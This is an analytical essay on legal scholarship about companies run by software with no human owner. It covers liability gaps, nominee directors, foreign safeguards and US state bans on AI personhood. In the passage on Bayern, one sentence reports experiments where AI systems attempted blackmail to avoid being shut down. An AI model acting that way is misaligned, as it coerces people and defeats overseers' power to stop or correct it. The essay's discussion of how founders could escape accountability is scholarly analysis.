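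Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021. It initially required a wide range of businesses to report their owners and others in control, as Leddy explains in *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule*. Its supporters hoped to expose the abuse of shell companies, which exist mainly on paper. The reports went to a confidential database at the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. The Act took effect on January 1, 2024, and a Texas court suspended it that December, according to Mondaq's *CTA Update Eleventh Circuit Declares CTA Constitutional*. A federal appeals court later ruled that the Act was constitutional.

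By the time of that judgment, the government had stopped applying the Act to American companies. FinCEN's interim rule of March 21, 2025 exempted all companies formed in the United States, and its final rule, adopted on August 11, 2026, kept the exemption, according to Venable's *FinCEN Finalizes a "Permanent" Corporate Transparency Act Rule* (2026). The final rule took effect three days later, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*.

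FinCEN will also delete the information that Americans have already reported, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Foreign companies covered by the Act must still report their foreign owners. Butler Snow cautions in *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* that the exemption is "not necessarily" the end of the Act for domestic companies. The exemption is a Treasury rule, and the statute remains in force.

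LoPucki was therefore too pessimistic about Congress but largely right about the result. In late 2026 someone who forms an LLC in the United States, whether for software or for a human, does not have to tell FinCEN who controls it. The reason differs somewhat from the one LoPucki gave. A national reporting duty would have stopped states from competing to offer secrecy, but the federal government itself removed that duty. The Treasury justified the change as relief for small businesses, an argument much like the one LoPucki had heard from the bill's opponents.

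LoPucki also makes a larger forecast that is harder to judge, that algorithmic entities are inevitable and will thrive first in crime. The article gives no real example of one, and writers in 2026 still relied on imagined cases, such as the one Arbel and colleagues set in 2030.

### Bayern's answer on danger

In 2019, Bayern described LoPucki's reaction as "honest horror" but left discussion of the benefits and dangers for "another time". He responded in his 2021 book, which places a section on the dangers of AI under the heading "Apparent Problems That Aren't Really Problems". The publisher's summary of that chapter, *The Advantages of Autonomous Organizations*, calls the objections "intuitively plausible but misguided".

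In the book's introduction, Bayern blames science fiction for much of the fear. If malicious AI takes over the world, he writes, "it's unlikely to do it by buying houses". This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that owning property in itself makes software dangerous, but it does not address LoPucki's narrower claim that a company would help criminal software to bank its money and hide.

Bayern also doubted that human-like AI was close. The preface describes a Silicon Valley entrepreneur who predicted that people would upload their minds within a decade. Bayern pointed out to him that the toilet in a rented Berkeley apartment did not flush. Bayern's doubt is less reassuring now, because by early 2026 Arbel and colleagues could cite AI systems that completed software tasks that take experts nearly five hours, and experiments in which AI systems attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down.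 Bayern's legal technique also works with simple software, so a crude program with a bank account could cause harm even without human-like AI.

Bayern's stronger argument is that people could benefit from such organisations. A donor who distrusts future trustees could leave money to a charity that awards grants by a fixed algorithm. A publisher could let independent software license its books, so that authors knew the publisher was not interfering. Both arrangements are valuable because the founder gives up the power to change them. LoPucki fears this loss of control because the founder also could not stop the charity if its algorithm went wrong. Bayern accepts that widespread use of such organisations would "raise new challenges for the legal system", but expects the law to cope with them.

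## Who answers for harm, and which safeguards the co-authors support

Bayern expects existing law to cope with companies run by software. The vending-machine business from the 2014 article is a simple test of that view. Suppose software runs the machines through a company with no human owner, and to save money, the software stops paying a contractor to check the refrigeration. A customer gets food poisoning and wins a $200,000 judgment, but the company's machines and cash are worth only $50,000.

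### Who pays the customer

The company pays first, because it is the legal person that sold the food. Once it has handed over everything it owns, the customer is still $150,000 short. An LLC with human owners could leave the same shortfall, since its members do not owe its debts. But here the software cancelled the checks. In an ordinary company a manager would usually have done so, and the customer could try suing that manager for carelessness.

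An accountability gap arises when an autonomous system causes harm and the law can hold no human responsible. LoPucki explains how a founder could exploit this gap by giving the software a general goal, such as earning as much as possible, and leaving it to choose the means. If the software then commits a crime, prosecutors may be unable to prove that the founder intended it, though they might prove a lesser charge of launching the software recklessly. If the founder was a company that has since dissolved, as in LoPucki's Delaware design, nobody remains to blame for failing to supervise the software.

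A customer seeking compensation is better placed than a prosecutor, because a civil claim does not usually require proof of intent. A founder who never tested the software might have to pay for a fault that existed at launch, but it would be much harder to blame the founder for behaviour the software developed five years later. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) adds that American law has not settled whether AI is a product, a service or something else. The classification matters because a maker can be liable for a defective product without having been careless.

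Section 6(5) of the German GmbH statute applies to shareholders who deliberately, or through gross negligence, let someone manage the company who may not be a director. They must compensate the company for damage that this person causes by breaching duties to it. Only humans may be directors of a GmbH, so the rule seems to suit software well.

The rule would probably not help the poisoned customer much. The shareholders owe the money to the company, so the customer benefits only if someone collects it on the company's behalf. The rule also refers to a "person" with duties, and software is not a person and has no duties. If the only shareholder is another company run by the same software, the claim is only against a second company with limited assets.

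LoPucki's account of the Model Business Corporation Act, a template for state corporation statutes, shows a similar weakness. The Act lets shareholders agree to abolish the board, and whoever takes over the board's powers also takes on a director's liability. In LoPucki's design, another company takes over those powers.

Human directors face a greater risk of liability under Swiss law. A board that properly delegates management to human managers is liable only if it was careless in choosing, instructing or monitoring them. Bayern and colleagues warn that Swiss courts might deny this protection to directors who delegate to software. The directors would then be liable for the software's decisions, including the decision to cancel the refrigeration checks, as if they had made those decisions themselves. Directors may not delegate some duties to anyone, such as overall supervision of the company.

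The company itself may cover such claims only to a limited extent, but a shareholder can promise to cover them. Bayern and colleagues mention such a promise as a way to find a director who is comfortable doing nothing. But the promise is worth only as much as the shareholder's assets, so a director who relied on a shell company's promise would still be taking a real risk.

### A human director who does as instructed

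Requiring a human director is the most common safeguard in the countries that Bayern, LoPucki and their colleagues examined. It depends on the human stopping the software from doing something harmful or illegal. LoPucki doubts that a human director would do so, because nominee directors hold the office but act on someone else's instructions.

Company law requires every director to act in the company's best interests. But LoPucki found that some people sell their services as compliant directors, and the busiest have each held more than 4,000 directorships. One sample contract requires the director to act "only under the express written instructions" of the shareholder and to resign within seven days of a request. Some directors sign a power of attorney that lets the person in control act in their place. In Delaware, a majority shareholder can generally remove a director immediately and without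 notice.

LoPucki sees no reason this would work less well if the shareholder were a company run by software. All the evidence comes from companies controlled by humans, but the inference is reasonable. A nominee who receives instructions by email may not know or care who wrote them, and a nominee who serves 4,000 companies cannot keep track of one company's refrigeration contracts.

A nominee may still be useful to the customer as someone to sue. LoPucki reads most of the foreign rules as meant to make a human accountable, without expecting that human to exercise independent judgment. In an Indian limited liability partnership, for example, two designated individuals are liable for penalties for breaches of the partnership statute. Such a rule could make a nominee more careful, as long as the penalty exceeds the nominee's fee and nobody else has agreed to cover the penalty.

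Chinese law deals with the threat of removal more directly. A small Chinese LLC needs a supervisor as well as a director. The supervisor checks the company's finances and the director's conduct, may not be a director or senior manager, and serves a three-year term. LoPucki treats China as an exception because an owner cannot replace the supervisor at will. The fixed term does not ensure that the supervisor is diligent, but it removes the owner's means of control, on which LoPucki's argument depends.

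British law defines a "shadow director" as a person whose instructions the directors usually follow, and requires companies to disclose who that is. The rule could expose a founder who secretly kept giving orders to a nominee. It fits software less well, because software is not a person.

### The blueprint's own concerns

Bayern and colleagues were also concerned about companies whose directors are free to disagree with the software. If its advice is usually good, managers may stop questioning it, like a driver whose attention wanders in a self-driving car. The co-authors suggested looking at how often managers consult the software, what they ask it, and how often they cite its answers to justify a decision. The co-authors thought managers' existing duty of care might be enough, although courts would need several disputes to work out how it applied.

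If a company has no humans, nobody can step in when circumstances change. Suppose a new food-safety law requires the vending company to do something that its operating agreement forbids, and the founder has given up the power to amend the agreement. Bayern and colleagues compare this with organisations built on blockchains, whose fixed commands sometimes turn out to be unwise. Someone needs the power to change the commands, but then the organisation is no longer independent of humans.

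Bayern, Möslein and colleagues expected such software to hire a programmer when it needed to adapt, and that programmer might become the only human with any influence over the company. Company law gives programmers no formal role and has "little or nothing to say" about them. The poisoned customer could sue a careless programmer under the general law, but could not rely on the duties that company law imposes on directors.

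Constitutional rights would become important once the state responded to the poisoning, perhaps by seizing the machines or refusing the company a licence. Bayern and colleagues describe three ways in which a court might read the law:

- The company has the same constitutional rights as any other company, whoever or whatever is inside it.
- Companies have such rights only because humans act through them, so a company without humans has none.
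- The company has some rights, such as the right to property, but not those with a more "human touch", such as free speech to influence elections.

The second reading would make regulation easiest, but it could also hurt people who deal with the company. If the state could take the machines without compensation, a customer might have nothing left to claim. The third reading avoids this and addresses LoPucki's concern about political spending, though courts would have to decide where to draw the line.

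Bayern, Möslein and colleagues thought courts were unlikely to exclude AI from constitutional rights from the start, because the technology develops in small steps. Judges could later rely on public policy to limit particular conduct. They also imagined a government using a company run by algorithms to assess taxes or run buses, and asked whether humans must always perform some of the state's essential tasks.

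### What the co-authors support individually

The joint article raises these concerns but recommends no safeguards. Bayern alone wrote the 2019 reply to Scherer and LoPucki, so it does not show what the other five think. The co-authors who wrote separately reached different conclusions.

In a passage from the 2015 article that LoPucki quotes, Bayern favours "at least experimentation" because passing a statute would be too slow and refusing all recognition would be too restrictive. Under this approach, the customer would rely on ordinary law, and legislators would act if such cases became common. But an experiment should be easy to stop, and the founder of an ownerless company deliberately gives up the power to stop it.

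The joint article's analysis of Swiss law, including the risk to directors, is based on Häusermann's 2016 paper. LoPucki quotes the paper's prediction that people will want software-run companies with "human-centric" objectives, such as profit or charity, more than companies that benefit no human. The prediction concerns demand rather than what the law should allow, but LoPucki takes it as a positive view of algorithmic entities.

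In a 2016 post about the joint article, Burri listed complacent managers and unregulated programmers among the problems policymakers would need to address. *Free Movement of Algorithms* (Burri 2018) argues that if one EU country's law gives legal personhood to a company run by AI, the other members must recognise it under the rules on freedom of establishment. They may take measures against the company only if no human controls it, because criminal law might then be impossible to enforce fully. They must still recognise such a company, but may require it to name a responsible human on its letterhead or in a register. That person would be criminally liable for the company's offences.

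Burri's safeguard would give prosecutors someone to charge after the founder leaves. But a company could hire a nominee for this role too, and punishing someone for decisions they could not control is hard to justify. The argument also depends on an EU country allowing such a company. Germany, the only current EU member the blueprint covers, requires a human director.

Grant took the most critical position. Grant also co-wrote a 2017 paper opposing legal personhood for AI, with the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the law professor Mihailis Diamantis. In *How do we hold AI itself accountable* (2018), Bryson writes that the two lawyers had "way more influence on the paper" than Bryson did.

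The three authors were responding to a European Parliament resolution that asked the European Commission to consider making advanced robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. They argue that legal personhood is a useful fiction, and that the law should extend it only if doing so serves the people the law already protects. Some earlier kinds of legal person lacked the money to meet their duties, while others had money but nobody could hold them to account. The authors conclude that AI personhood would create similar problems and that no moral need outweighs them.

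The paper was about creating a new legal status, while the blueprint uses existing companies, but the paper's warning about legal persons without money also applies to the vending company. Grant's two publications are consistent, because the blueprint does not recommend such companies. Burri also thought electronic personhood was unlikely, but for different reasons. The EU probably lacked the power to create it, and its member states might never agree.

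The joint article does not commit Möslein or Williams to any particular safeguard. It states that all six authors contributed equally, so even its German and British sections cannot be treated as one person's view.

### Newer proposals that keep a human owner

If the vending company were one of the A-corps that Arbel and colleagues propose, the poisoned customer could use the company's digital certificate to trace the decision about refrigeration to a human owner. Damages would still come first from the company's assets. The owner might also be responsible, but only if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. An owner who had taken sensible precautions might owe nothing, so A-corps would only narrow the accountability gap. Arbel and colleagues do not think voluntary adoption would be enough, and they discuss making A-corps compulsory.

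Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, proposes that an AI run an operating company with a limited purpose, while humans control the holding company that owns it. Brensing presents this as a precaution, since serious harm is possible and nobody knows whether advanced AI might be conscious. Unlike the blueprint's final step, the arrangement would be reversible. A pilot using EU limited companies is under development.

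Brensing describes the holding company as carrying ultimate human liability. But a holding company normally has limited liability too, so the people behind it would not owe the missing $150,000 unless they had guaranteed it or the law made them pay. The customer's chance of recovering the money therefore depends on how much the holding company has.

Brensing discusses two 2025 proposals that deal with assets more directly. Hadfield and Koh suggest that AI agents with legal personhood should have to hold assets that a court could seize. This would help the customer if the required amount were high enough. Okuno and Okuno would divide an LLC into units, one for each use of an AI model, each with its own assets and liabilities. That could hurt the customer, who would be unable to reach money earned by the other units.

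### State laws against AI personhood

Some American states have tried to prevent AI from becoming a legal person. One motive is the fear that companies will blame their software for accidents. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) attributes this fear to the sponsor of an Oklahoma bill, which passed the state's House of Representatives by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026.

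In September 2026, AI Frontiers listed Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee as states that had banned AI personhood. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, shows that North Dakota does not belong on the list, because its legislature removed the ban before passing the bill and left only a general definition of "person". Tennessee may not belong either. According to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026), its bill excludes AI from the definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person". Companies are not natural persons either, so this wording alone would not stop AI from having the kind of personhood companies have.

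| State | Status in September 2026 | What the measure does |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | Bars granting personhood to AI |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | Bars government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | Defines "person" but contains no ban |
| Tennessee | Law since 2026 | Excludes AI from "natural person" and related terms |
| Ohio | Bill | Would bar AI personhood and AI company officers, directors and managers |
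| Missouri | Bill | Would do the same and bar AI from owning property |

None of the four laws appears to prevent a cross-owned pair, because the two companies are the legal persons. AI Frontiers also notes that these laws do not address whether a non-person can run a corporation. But Linda Halsey, a legal scholar whom Liebman cites, argued in 2024 that Idaho should repeal its ban because it conflicts with the personhood of "autonomous corporations" run by AI. Utah's wording gives opponents a better argument, because a court that enforced the software's decisions might seem to recognise the software as a person. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has also challenged Utah's law in a lawsuit that The Regulatory Review described as pending in June 2026.

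The bills in Ohio and Missouri bear more directly on the blueprint. The Ohio bill would bar an AI system from serving as "any officer, director, manager, or similar role" in a legal entity, and would void any such appointment. The Missouri Senate bill lists the same roles. Didonna (2026) reports in *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers* that the Missouri bill would also stop AI from owning property. In the blueprint, however, the company owns everything.

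A founder could argue that a cross-owned pair complies even with these bills, because the operating agreements adopt the software's output without appointing the software to any office. A judge could answer that software which makes every decision has a "similar role" to a manager, whatever the agreement calls it. Even if the judge were right, the founder could register both companies in another state and rely on the internal affairs doctrine.
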